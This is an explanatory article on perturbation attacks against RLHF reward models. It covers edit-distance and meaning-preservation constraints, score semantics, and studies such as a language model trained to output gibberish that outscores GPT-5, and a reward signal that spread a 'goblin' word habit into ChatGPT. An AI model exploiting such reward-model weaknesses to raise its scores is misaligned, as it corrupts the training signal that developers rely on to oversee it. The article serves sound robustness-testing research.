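# Edit-distance and meaning-preservation constraints in perturbation attacks on reward models

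## Reward models, perturbation attacks and why edits need limits

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Companies train chatbots to produce responses that score highly, so errors in the scores can affect how the chatbots behave. In a perturbation attack, a tester looks for such errors by editing a response, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym, and checking whether the score changes when it should not. A changed score is evidence of an error only if the edited response is as good as the original. Testers therefore cap the number of characters or words they change, or require a minimum similarity in meaning between the original and the edited text. Most of these limits come from older attacks on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative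 film reviews.

### Scores and preference probabilities

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual stages in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then collect preference pairs, in which a human labeler has chosen one of two responses to the same prompt and rejected the other. They train the reward model on these pairs. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, and training shifts it towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

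The developer Skywork includes an arithmetic example in the documentation for two of its reward models. In the prompt, Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. One response correctly concludes in three steps that each person gets 3 apples. The other is identical until the last step, where it omits "herself and", divides 9 apples between two people, gets 4.5 and concludes that each person gets 4. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scores the correct response at 13.6875 and the wrong one at −9.1875. Its 27-billion-parameter model scores them at 0.5625 and −8.5.

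These numbers have no unit and no natural zero. What gives them a meaning is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two things. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's worth plus some random noise and picks the higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the theory yields exactly this formula. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73% and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. On the apple problem, the larger Skywork model's gap of about 9 points implies that a person would prefer the wrong response roughly once in 8,600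 comparisons. The smaller model's gap of almost 23 points implies once in 8.6 billion, which is more certainty than any panel of human raters could justify.

During training, the developer uses the formula to compute the probability of the human's choice in each preference pair from the model's current scores, then adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. This penalty is 0.69 when the two scores tie, about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, and 1.31 when it trails by one. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The larger Skywork model's score of 0.5625 for a correct answer therefore doesn't indicate weak approval.

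The effect of a two-point change in score depends on the reward model and on the gap between the responses before the edit. If the chosen response leads by one point, an edit that raises the rejected response by two points turns a 73% preference into a 27% one. On the apple problem, the same two-point rise would make no important difference. The penalty also has no term that ties a response's score to the score of its paraphrase. If a reward model is stable under rewording, that stability comes from the underlying language model or the variety of the training pairs, and neither guarantees it.

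### Why brittleness matters

Brittleness is a reward model's tendency to change its score or ranking without a corresponding change in the quality of the response. A little brittleness might be dismissed as noise in a model that only graded ordinary answers. It is more serious in RLHF, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the response is better. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) therefore treat the policy as an adversary of the reward model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

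OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after the launch of GPT‑5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without either word. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. The audit was not a controlled edit, because it compared separate outputs that will have differed in other ways too. Still, the case shows how a preference for a single word can spread from a reward signal into a deployed product.

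In a more deliberate attack, described in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model only on the scores of a newer Skywork reward model, which ranked first on a standard benchmark. They passed the attacker's output through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary, so the reward model received nonsense, and training favoured the nonsense that scored highest. The gibberish averaged 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT‑5's answers to the same 100 prompts, and all 800 gibberish samples outscored GPT‑5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) averaged −3.42, so the reward model was not simply lenient towards nonsense, and finding the high-scoring gibberish took a search.

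More ordinary failures are also common. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and a "hacked" counterpart. Depending on the model, the good response scored higher in an average of 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one category, hedge stripping, one model picked the good response only 21.43% of the time. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most subcategories.

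Zhang and colleagues set no limit on how far the text could depart from a sensible answer. They didn't need one, because gibberish is clearly worse than a competent reply, so the reward model is clearly wrong. An edit that leaves a readable response is harder to judge, because some small edits should change the score. A reward model whose scores never changed after a small edit would have scored the two apple responses alike. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which concerns reward models that grade reasoning step by step, therefore requires that scores stay the same when an edit only rephrases and fall substantially when an edit corrupts the reasoning. Before testing whether a score stays the same, a tester has to know that the edit has not corrupted the reasoning.

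### Why text has no safe distance

In research on image classifiers, an adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to make one. The method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. In the paper's demonstration on a photograph, the amount was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such small steps are enough because their effects add up. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, a step of ε on every input shifts the output by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

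A limit on the largest pixel change lets a tester treat a changed answer from an image classifier as an error without asking a human judge. If no pixel has changed by more than the precision of the file, the picture looks the same and shows the same thing, so the classifier's answer should not change.

Even for images, pixel distance is a reliable guide to visual similarity only when it is small enough. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that a small enough pixel distance makes two images indistinguishable, but note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel produces a large distance even though a viewer would barely notice the change. When the permitted distance is larger, the images at exactly that distance include some that look almost untouched and some that look obviously different.

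In text, a small edit does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Changing the 3 in "Each person gets 3 apples" to a 4 is a single-character edit, the smallest possible, yet it makes a true sentence false. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A narrow exception is that some Cyrillic letters look identical to Latin ones, and Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) include this substitution among their edits to reward-model inputs in *reWordBench*. Conversely, a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Counting edits therefore bounds how much of a text has changed but doesn't show whether the change mattered.

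### The four parts of an attack

Researchers who attacked text classifiers needed a substitute for the pixel limit, and they chose many incompatible ones. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reimplemented 16 published attacks in a software library, *TextAttack*, and found that all of them could be described with the same four parts. The goal defines which change in the model's output counts as success. The transformation, or permitted edit, generates candidate texts from the current one. The constraints exclude candidates that would not be a fair test. The search method selects which candidates to try, and in what order, by querying the model. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts the same scheme and treats every attack as a constrained search problem.

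Two well-known attacks on classifiers, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, fill in the four parts like this:

| Part | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label, or one particular wrong label |
| Permitted edit | Replace a word with a near-synonym | Insert, delete or substitute a character, or swap two neighbors |
| Constraints | Closeness of the swapped words, same part of speech, minimum sentence similarity | Maximum edit distance |
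| Search method | Rank words by importance, then edit greedily | Rank words by importance, then edit greedily |

Edit distance here means the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. In the library's example, TextFooler changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a sentiment classifier that labeled the original positive with 99% confidence labels the new version negative with 100% confidence.

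An attack designed for a classifier needs a new goal when it is used on a reward model, because a reward model outputs scores instead of labels. Tamber and colleagues count their word and character edits as successful when an edited rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. The other three parts of the attack can stay the same, and often do. The constraints may not suit reward models, though, because their designers wanted to keep a label correct, and a response can keep its meaning while losing some of its quality.

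Separating an attack's search method from its constraints also prevents a common misreading of results, in which looser constraints are mistaken for a better search. TextFooler's designers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym-swapping attack, but TextFooler also had a looser constraint on which words counted as synonyms, with a similarity threshold of 0.5 against GeneticAttack's 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's was more successful. An attack's success rate is the share of texts for which it finds an edit that meets both its goal and its constraints, so the rate depends on the goal and constraints as much as on the model under test.

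### Four families of constraint

The same study sorts the constraints used in attacks on classifiers into four categories and illustrates a violation of each with the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Family | What it requires | An edit that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The edited text means the same | "Shall I compare thee to a **winter's** day?" |
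| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I **compares** thee to a summer's day?" |
| Character overlap | The two strings stay close, for instance in edit distance | "Shall **i conpp$haaare** thee to a **5umm3r's** day?" |
| Not looking tampered with | A reader would not suspect a change | "**Am I gonna** compare thee to a summer's day?" |

An edit can easily satisfy one family of constraints while violating another. "Winter's" changes only a few characters and is grammatical, but it reverses the compliment. "Gonna" keeps the meaning and would go unnoticed in a text message, but it jars here because the rest of the line is four centuries old.

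Which kinds of constraints an attack should respect depends on who is attacking and who is watching, a point that Morris and colleagues take from Gilmer and colleagues. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and tolerate cropping and borders. The stream must preserve the match but doesn't have to look unaltered. A spammer doesn't start from a particular original, so a limit on the distance from one would make no sense.

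A policy in RLHF resembles the spammer more than a forger. No person inspects each response before the reward model scores it, and the policy can produce any text, as the gibberish experiment demonstrated. Stealth therefore gives a tester little reason to limit edits to a response. The remaining reason for limits is that they let the tester know how the score should have changed, if at all. This gives grammar and visible signs of tampering a different role than they had with classifiers. A grammatical slip does not turn a positive film review into a negative one, but it may well make a chatbot's answer worse, so a reward model that gives the answer a lower score could be correct.

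Constraints meant to preserve meaning can also fail to do so. Morris and colleagues collected examples of successful TextFooler attacks, including one on a review that praised a film as a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. The edit passed the attack's similarity checks and counted towards its success rate as a classifier error, although many readers would have switched too. In any test of a reward model with bounded edits, a change in score could likewise be the reward model's error or the result of a real change in the quality of the response.

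## What an edit must leave unchanged: meaning, quality or ranking

For a classifier of film reviews, an edit that keeps the meaning almost always keeps the correct label. Morris and colleagues state as a general rule that the correct output stays the same as long as the meaning does, but they allow for exceptions. Their example is a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but moves the passage towards the Early Modern label, and it can change the correct answer because the classifier's task is to judge wording.

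A reward model also has to score wording, because people comparing two chatbot responses care about spelling, tone, length and layout as well as truth and relevance. A response with a typo in every line means the same as the clean original, but most readers would still pick the original. An edit that keeps the meaning can therefore deserve a different score, which is rare in text classification but normal for reward models.

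### How far style moves people's preferences

This matters because style affects which responses people prefer. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much, using about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. They had a language model grade each response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and fitted a statistical model of the votes that separates the effect of accuracy from those of length, formatting and tone. For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical rival wins 60% of the time, while a response with a perfect accuracy score beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. Serious inaccuracy has a larger effect, since a 7 beats a 3 in 73% of comparisons.

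Users also differ in what they prefer. A response with a table wins 54% of the time on average, but 42% of users prefer the version without one, and 46% dislike emoji. The right tone can depend on the prompt. In the preference data that *HumT DumT* (2025) analyzed, preferred responses were slightly less human-like in tone overall, but slightly more human-like when the user had only said hello. Any single quality score for a response is therefore an average over some group of people and prompts.

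Votes on naturally occurring responses cannot fully isolate the effect of style, because longer responses usually contain more information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, notes that an earlier analysis of the Arena rankings adjusted for length and formatting but could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to holding content fixed. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add more of one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, roughly cancels the general effects of rewriting. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers ran four reward models on the same kind of pairs.

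People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1% of pairs. Length had helped in the Arena votes, but it hurt with people here, where it was mostly padding. People preferred the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the models. With list formatting, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, which matched the human rate. The edits didn't fully separate style from content. In the paper's sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day.

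Compared with the human votes, the 47.5% for jargon is far from ideal, and the 89.5% for lists is not a severe bias. A tester who assumed that none of these rewrites changed quality would conclude the opposite, because they would expect an unbiased model to score 50%.

### The error and its four cases

A score change has to be compared with the change that the edit deserved. Let r be the reward model's score and q the true quality of a response, meaning how good people would find it. The error that an edit exposes is

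error = [r(edited) − r(original)] − [q(edited) − q(original)].

An error of zero means that the score and the quality changed by the same amount. The four cases in the table use invented numbers and treat r and q as if they were on the same scale.

| Edit and result | Change in quality | Change in score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos added, score falls | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Typos added, score rises | −1 | +1 | +2 |
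| Correct digit replaced by a wrong one, score unchanged | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Neutral rewording, score falls | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A tester who counts every score change as an error would wrongly flag the first row and miss the third. The score change in the first row could still be the wrong size. If the typos made the response only slightly worse, justifying a 1-point drop, and the score fell by 4, the drop would be 3 points too large.

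The last two rows are opposite failures, and both have names in research on classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity-based examples, where a small edit changes the prediction but not the correct label, from invariance-based examples, where the edit changes the correct label but not the prediction. It found that defending image classifiers against sensitivity-based attacks made them more vulnerable to invariance-based ones. For text, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the two kinds fickle and obstinate examples, and creates obstinate ones by inserting negations or replacing words with their antonyms.

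Something similar could happen with reward models. Wu and colleagues trained one with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and it lost 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on unedited pairs, depending on the category. That loss is only suggestive, because the same training raised accuracy on most categories of edited pairs, and nobody tested whether the model still caught wrong digits. It is still a reason to test reward models on both paraphrases and small edits that introduce errors, since a model could pass a paraphrase test by ignoring small differences that matter.

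### Why most tests compare rankings

The formula subtracts quality from reward, so the two need a common scale. In principle, the Bradley–Terry model provides one if q is defined so that the difference in q between two responses is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Fradkin and colleagues measure their users' tastes in these units, and the 60% win rate for the longer response corresponds to a difference of about 0.4. A perfectly calibrated reward model would produce the same differences. In real reward models, the differences vary even from one model to another. For example, the two Skywork models scored the same pair of apple answers 9 and 23 points apart.

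Measuring q directly also takes many votes. If people prefer the original to the edited version 57% of the time, a tester needs roughly 200 votes on that pair before the 95% margin of error excludes an even split. Collecting that many votes per pair is impractical for a test with thousands of edited responses.

The direction of a preference is much easier to establish than its size. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore count how often the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions, which uses only the signs in the error formula. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs.

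The reward models chose the flattering rewrites about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Comparing only the overall rates, rather than counting pair by pair, would have hidden this disagreement. Some of it is noise in the human votes, because the three raters were often split on flattery.

### Evidence that some score drops are deserved

In practice, some edits do real damage and the score rightly falls, as in the first row of the table. Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognize AI-written text. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) tried to erase watermarks by editing the text, and used a recent Skywork reward model to measure how much each kind of edit damaged it. The texts came from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 100 prompts per condition.

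| Edit | How it works | Mean score change, smaller / larger Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence reordering | Shuffles the sentences at random | −0.7 / −1.4 |
| Thesaurus swap | Gives each word a 30% chance of replacement by a listed synonym, if one exists | −3.3 / −3.8 |
| Context-based swap | Replaces 30% of longer words with a language model's best guess for the gap | −5.6 / −6.8 |
| Random substitution | Replaces up to 15% of words with unrelated words of similar length | −6.8 / −7.7 |

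Context-based swaps lowered the reward model's scores more than thesaurus swaps did, even though they read smoothly and thesaurus swaps often produce awkward words. The researchers suggest that the language model tends to fill a gap with a common word that fits the sentence but is vaguer than the original, and that the reward model penalizes lost precision more than awkwardness. If so, the lower score is a reasonable response to worse text. However, the context-based method also changed more words, because the thesaurus method skips the many words that have no listed synonym, and this may explain part of the difference.

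Random substitution is better evidence. It had the lowest nominal rate of the three word-level edits but produced the largest fall in score, so the number of changed words cannot fully explain the result. Substituting unrelated words plainly damages a text, so the score should fall, but no people rated the edited texts to show by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 5.6 points implies that readers would prefer the unedited version 99.6% of the time, which seems high for texts that a small model wrote and a watermark had often already damaged.

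An average can hide both warranted and unwarranted score changes, as sentence reordering shows. The mean score barely moved, but 28% of the shuffled texts lost 3 points or more, and gains on other texts offset those losses. Randomly shuffling sentences seldom improves a text, so some of the gains probably belong in the table's second row, where the score rises as the quality falls.

### Equal scores for equivalent texts

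Testers use three main standards to decide whether a reward model passes or fails. Under the simplest, the model must give the original and edited responses nearly the same score. Wu and colleagues start from the definition that an ideal model's score should stay about the same when the meaning of the prompt and response is unchanged. In the error formula, this standard assumes that the change in quality is zero, so the whole score change counts as error.

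The assumption that an edit which preserves meaning also preserves quality is plausible when no reader can see the edit, such as swapping a Latin letter for its Cyrillic lookalike. It fails for visible changes of style. Wu and colleagues note that wrapping a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but could justify a lower score, so they judge models mainly by rankings.

Even a good paraphrase can raise or lower quality. Harel-Canada and Sahai ran a large paraphrasing model over the watermarked texts. Paraphrasing raised the mean score by 4.4 points for the smaller Gemma and 2.7 for the larger on texts with a watermark that had made the writing repetitive. It lowered the score by 1.1 and 1.4 on texts with their own watermark, which had done less damage. The paraphraser probably repaired bad text and slightly worsened better text. A test that required equal scores would have counted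 both changes as errors.

### Unchanged ranking when both responses get the same edit

Wu and colleagues instead edit both responses in a preference pair and check whether the chosen one still scores higher. They reason that putting quotation marks around both responses affects the style of both equally, so the ranking should not change.

Equal harm is more than the test strictly needs. Suppose the chosen response is better than the rejected one by a gap g, and the edit lowers their quality by h(chosen) and h(rejected). The chosen response is still better afterwards whenever

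h(chosen) − h(rejected) < g.

Therefore, the closer two responses are in quality, the smaller the difference in damage needed to reverse their correct ranking.

The same kind of edit can damage one response more than the other, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. One of the edits in *reWordBench* deletes a random word from each response. In the example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Two of the three possible deletions from the chosen response leave it naming only one animal, which no longer answers the prompt. The rejected response still names at least two animals whichever word is deleted. When the chosen response loses an animal, the reward model should reverse its ranking, but the test would record the reversal as a failure.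 Wu and colleagues redraw deletions that fall below a similarity threshold, so the test's fairness depends on whether that filter catches these cases.

Small edits are especially likely to make short, exact answers wrong. One random character substitution turns a chosen answer of "1912" into a wrong date, whereas a long, vague response about the early twentieth century would keep its meaning after dozens of substitutions. Editing a fixed share of the words does not solve this problem, because the value of an exact answer depends on very few of them.

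The same-edit standard also misses errors shared by both responses. If typos raised both scores by 5 points, the ranking would stay the same and the model would pass. That would be a serious flaw in RLHF, where a policy's misspelled responses are scored against its clean ones, because training would favour typos. Wu and colleagues observe that some edits changed the raw scores drastically but had little effect on ranking accuracy.

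*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It checks whether an edit systematically lowers the probability that a reward model assigns to the chosen response winning, even if the ranking holds. This detects weaknesses that a ranking test misses, but it requires the edit to preserve the size of the quality gap between the responses as well as its direction.

That is a demanding requirement for their edits, which include expanding a response, reformatting it and translating it into another language. They describe the results as semantically equivalent to the originals. On chat prompts, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models. But when both responses to an English question are in a language the user can't read, the better one loses most of its advantage, so confidence should fall towards 50%. Some of the 22 models may still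 handle other languages poorly, but the test cannot distinguish that weakness from a justified loss of confidence.

### An edited rejected response against the untouched chosen one

Tamber and colleagues search for an edit that raises the rejected response's score above the chosen one's. They leave the chosen response unchanged, so they need to assume only that the edit did not improve the rejected response by more than the original gap in quality, not that edits harm both responses equally. Typos, duplicated words and deletions nearly always make a response worse, so the assumption usually holds for these edits, and the tester doesn't need to know how much worse the response became.

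They apply a related rule when they insert an unrelated sentence into the chosen response, counting any rise in score as a failure. This rule also requires knowing only whether the edit improves or worsens quality, and it directly tests for the error in the table's second row.

The standard fails when an edit repairs the rejected response. In the apple problem, the wrong answer ends by giving each person 4 apples. Changing the 4 to a 3 makes the conclusion correct, although the working is still wrong. A random edit would rarely make that change, but a search tries many edits and keeps those that raise the score. If the reward model scores correct answers higher, the search will move towards repairs. The risk is greater when a language model proposes the replacement words, as in one of Tamber and colleagues' attacks, because its suggestions are meant to fit the context.

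The original ranking must also be right. Tamber and colleagues discard any prompt on which one of their reward models already scores a rejected response above the chosen one, which removes many doubtful pairs. This filter runs before editing starts, so it cannot catch edits that repair a rejected response. Their success criterion compares only the two scores, so a rejected response that has become better than the chosen one counts as a successful attack, just as one that is still worse but scores higher does.

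## Counting edits in characters, words and tokens

The simplest way to keep an edited response close to the original is to cap the number of changes. Testers have counted changes in characters, words, tokens and even search steps, and the same edit can count as one change in one unit and four in another.

### Computing an edit distance

The standard count is the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance. A small table is enough to compute it. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the original and the first j characters of the edited text. Reducing i characters to nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i. Building j characters from nothing takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j. Every other entry follows from three of its neighbors:

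D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution or match. For "form" and "from", the table looks like this:

| | (empty) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **f** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
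| **r** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **m** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In row "o", column "r", for example, the options are 1 + 1 from above, 1 + 1 from the left and 0 + 1 from the diagonal, so the entry is 1. The answer is the bottom-right entry, 2.

Typing "from" for "form" is one slip, but the Levenshtein distance counts it as two edits. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) therefore count a swap of neighboring letters as two edits in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the paper that introduced DeepWordBug. A variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts the swap as one.

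The recurrence also works on lists of words or tokens. A tester can restrict which operations are allowed, and *AdaptDel* (2025), a method for proving that classifiers are robust, notes that the distance then depends on which text you start from. With deletions alone, turning "not safe" into "safe" takes four character edits, but "safe" can't be turned into "not safe".

### Small counts and large changes in meaning

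Inserting one character turns "Take 5 mg" into "Take 50 mg" and multiplies the dose by ten. Removing "not " from "Do not take with alcohol" takes four character deletions. Changing the "t" in "not" to "w" gives "Do now take with alcohol", at a distance of 1.

Gao and colleagues argue that a random typo seldom turns one word into another, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. The argument is weaker for short words. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and "not" is one letter away from "now", "hot", "net" and "nut". Numbers are even easier to change this way, because replacing one digit with another almost always gives a valid number.

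A paraphrase can preserve meaning even when its edit distance is large. Wu and colleagues paraphrase the answer "Dolphin and shark." as "Shark and dolphin." Each version is 18 characters long, and the distance between them is 14 character edits. A cap of four character edits would reject this paraphrase but allow all three changes to the medical advice.

Counting words has the same weakness. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran attacks designed for classifiers against language models that grade scientific papers. In one sentence, BERT-Attack replaced "implicit" with "explicit", a two-character change. In the same sentence, another attack, TextFooler, changed "The model can also be used" to "The paragon can also be used". Both edits count as one word, although the first replaces a word with its opposite and the second produces nonsense.

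An edit count also doesn't predict how much the edits will affect a model. *Adv-BERT* (2020) added typos to film reviews and tested a classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google. One typo in the most informative word cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while ten typos in the least informative words lowered it only to 83.9%.

### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
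|---|---|---|
| Characters changed | Insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters | Whether the character was a digit in a dose or a letter in a long word |
| Share of words changed | Changed words divided by the length of the text | Whether the new word is a typo, a synonym or an antonym |
| Chance of a typo per word | The average rate of random slips | How many slips a particular response gets, and where |
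| Tokens swapped | Positions where the model receives a different token | How much a reader sees change |
| Tokens appended | The length of the added text | What the addition means and whether it contradicts the response |
| Search steps | Rounds of trying and selecting edits | How far the final text is from the original |

A count of replaced words leaves out appended text. One of the edits by Wu and colleagues adds five phrases to the end of a response, each either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". The count is zero because no original word changes, but the three-word answer about dolphins and sharks grows to at least 23 words, most of them pointless.

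A cap on search steps limits only the attacker's effort. A search capped at 512 steps might use most of them on the same few words or change a different word at each step.

Edit percentages also need a definition. Lin and colleagues report average character changes of 0.9% for DeepWordBug, 7.6% for TextFooler, 13.6% for BERT-Attack and 131% for an attack that rewrites sentences in a biblical style. They measured only the sentences that had changed, so the share of the whole attacked paper was lower. They divided the number of changed characters by the average length of the old and new sentences. Levenshtein distance cannot exceed the length of the longer sentence, so 131% would require one version to be nearly twice as long as the other. Their sample rewrite is only slightly longer than the original, which suggests that they did not count the minimum number of edits.

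### Tokenizers and look-alike letters

These units don't convert at a fixed ratio, mainly because of how language models process text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model a number for each piece. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling of it is usually missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives three examples with the word "development", which is normally one token. The last three columns below give the edit distance in each unit.

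| Misspelling | Tokens | Characters | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| develoment | de, vel, oment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| develpoment | de, vel, p, oment | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A single token edit can also change many characters. Swapping the token "development" for an unrelated whole-word token can change every character. Tokens can also change while the text stays the same. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compares the typo "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", with the correctly spelled "young" split into "y" and "oung". The second version has no character edits. It serves as a control because a typo both misspells a word and splits it into more tokens, and either change could affect the model.

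Tokenizers also differ in how many tokens they use per word. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* and found that the average English word took between 1.14 and 4.40 tokens (the highest figure was for a tokenizer that works on single bytes). A budget of 20 tokens therefore covers about 17 words with one tokenizer and fewer than 5 with another, so the same budget can allow very different attacks on reward models with different tokenizers.

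Character, byte and token counts differ most for look-alike letters. Swapping a Latin "a" for its Cyrillic lookalike changes nothing for a reader, but the edit counts as one character, two bytes and often several tokens. This is because the computer stores the new letter as a different character, in two bytes instead of one, and the word no longer matches its usual token. Replacing every possible letter in a response would leave the text looking the same but produce a very large edit distance, so a strict character cap would exclude it.

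Some tokenizers undo certain edits before the text reaches the model. Altıntaş and colleagues explain that the XGLM model's tokenizer first converts many decorative letters to plain ones. A tester who counts characters would record an edit in these cases, even though the model received the original text.

### The effect of length

A limit of 10% of words allows 2 changes in a 20-word answer and 40 in a 400-word one. A fixed limit allows a larger share of the words to be changed in a shorter text. Gao and colleagues allowed 30 character edits per text, and a single edit was usually enough to make a word unrecognizable to their word-based classifier. They point out that the average email in their spam dataset has 190 words, so 30 edits affect only 16% of them. But the average item in their news dataset has 40.6 words, so the same limit allows an attacker to misspell 74% of them.

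For a reward model, it matters how often the edits alter the part that makes an answer correct. If that part is a single number, random typos in 10% of words alter it 10% of the time, whatever the answer's length. With exactly two random typos, the chance falls from 10% in a 20-word answer to 0.5% in a 400-word one.

Unequal lengths within a preference pair can also bias a test. If each word had an independent 30% chance of a typo, the three-word answer "Dolphin and shark." would remain unchanged 34% of the time, compared with only 6% for the eight-word rejected answer from the same pair.

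Longer texts also give a search more options. Suppose an attack may replace 4 words in a 200-word response, with 50 possible substitutes for each. There are

(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) / 24 = 64,684,950

ways to choose the positions and 50⁴ = 6,250,000 ways to fill them, which makes about 4 × 10¹⁴ different texts. If the reward model misjudged only one in a trillion of these, there would still be about 400 errors to find. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the test itself, such as edits that repair a rejected response and slip past the constraints.

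Those four words are only 2% of the response. A 10% limit allows changes to 20 words, and the number of texts with that many changes rises to about 1.5 × 10⁶¹, compared with 475,000 for a 20-word response under the same limit. A reward model may therefore look more brittle on long responses because the attack had more chances. A search covers very little of this space. Testing the importance of all 200 words and then trying 50 substitutes at four of them takes about 400 queries, so a failed search is weak evidence that no damaging edit exists.

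### How the classifier attacks set their limits

The early attacks on classifiers used different limits. The DeepWordBug experiments varied the cap of 30, and 5 edits were already enough to fool the classifier on many texts. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) instead set a minimum similarity for the whole text and restricted how each word could change. For example, it swaps letters only in words of more than four letters, and leaves the first and last letters in place. It inserts spaces only into words shorter than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real ones.

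TextFooler does not cap the number of words it can change. It works through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones, and considers up to 50 near-synonyms for each (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?*). It stops when the label changes or the words run out. The researchers therefore report the share of changed words as a result of the attack.

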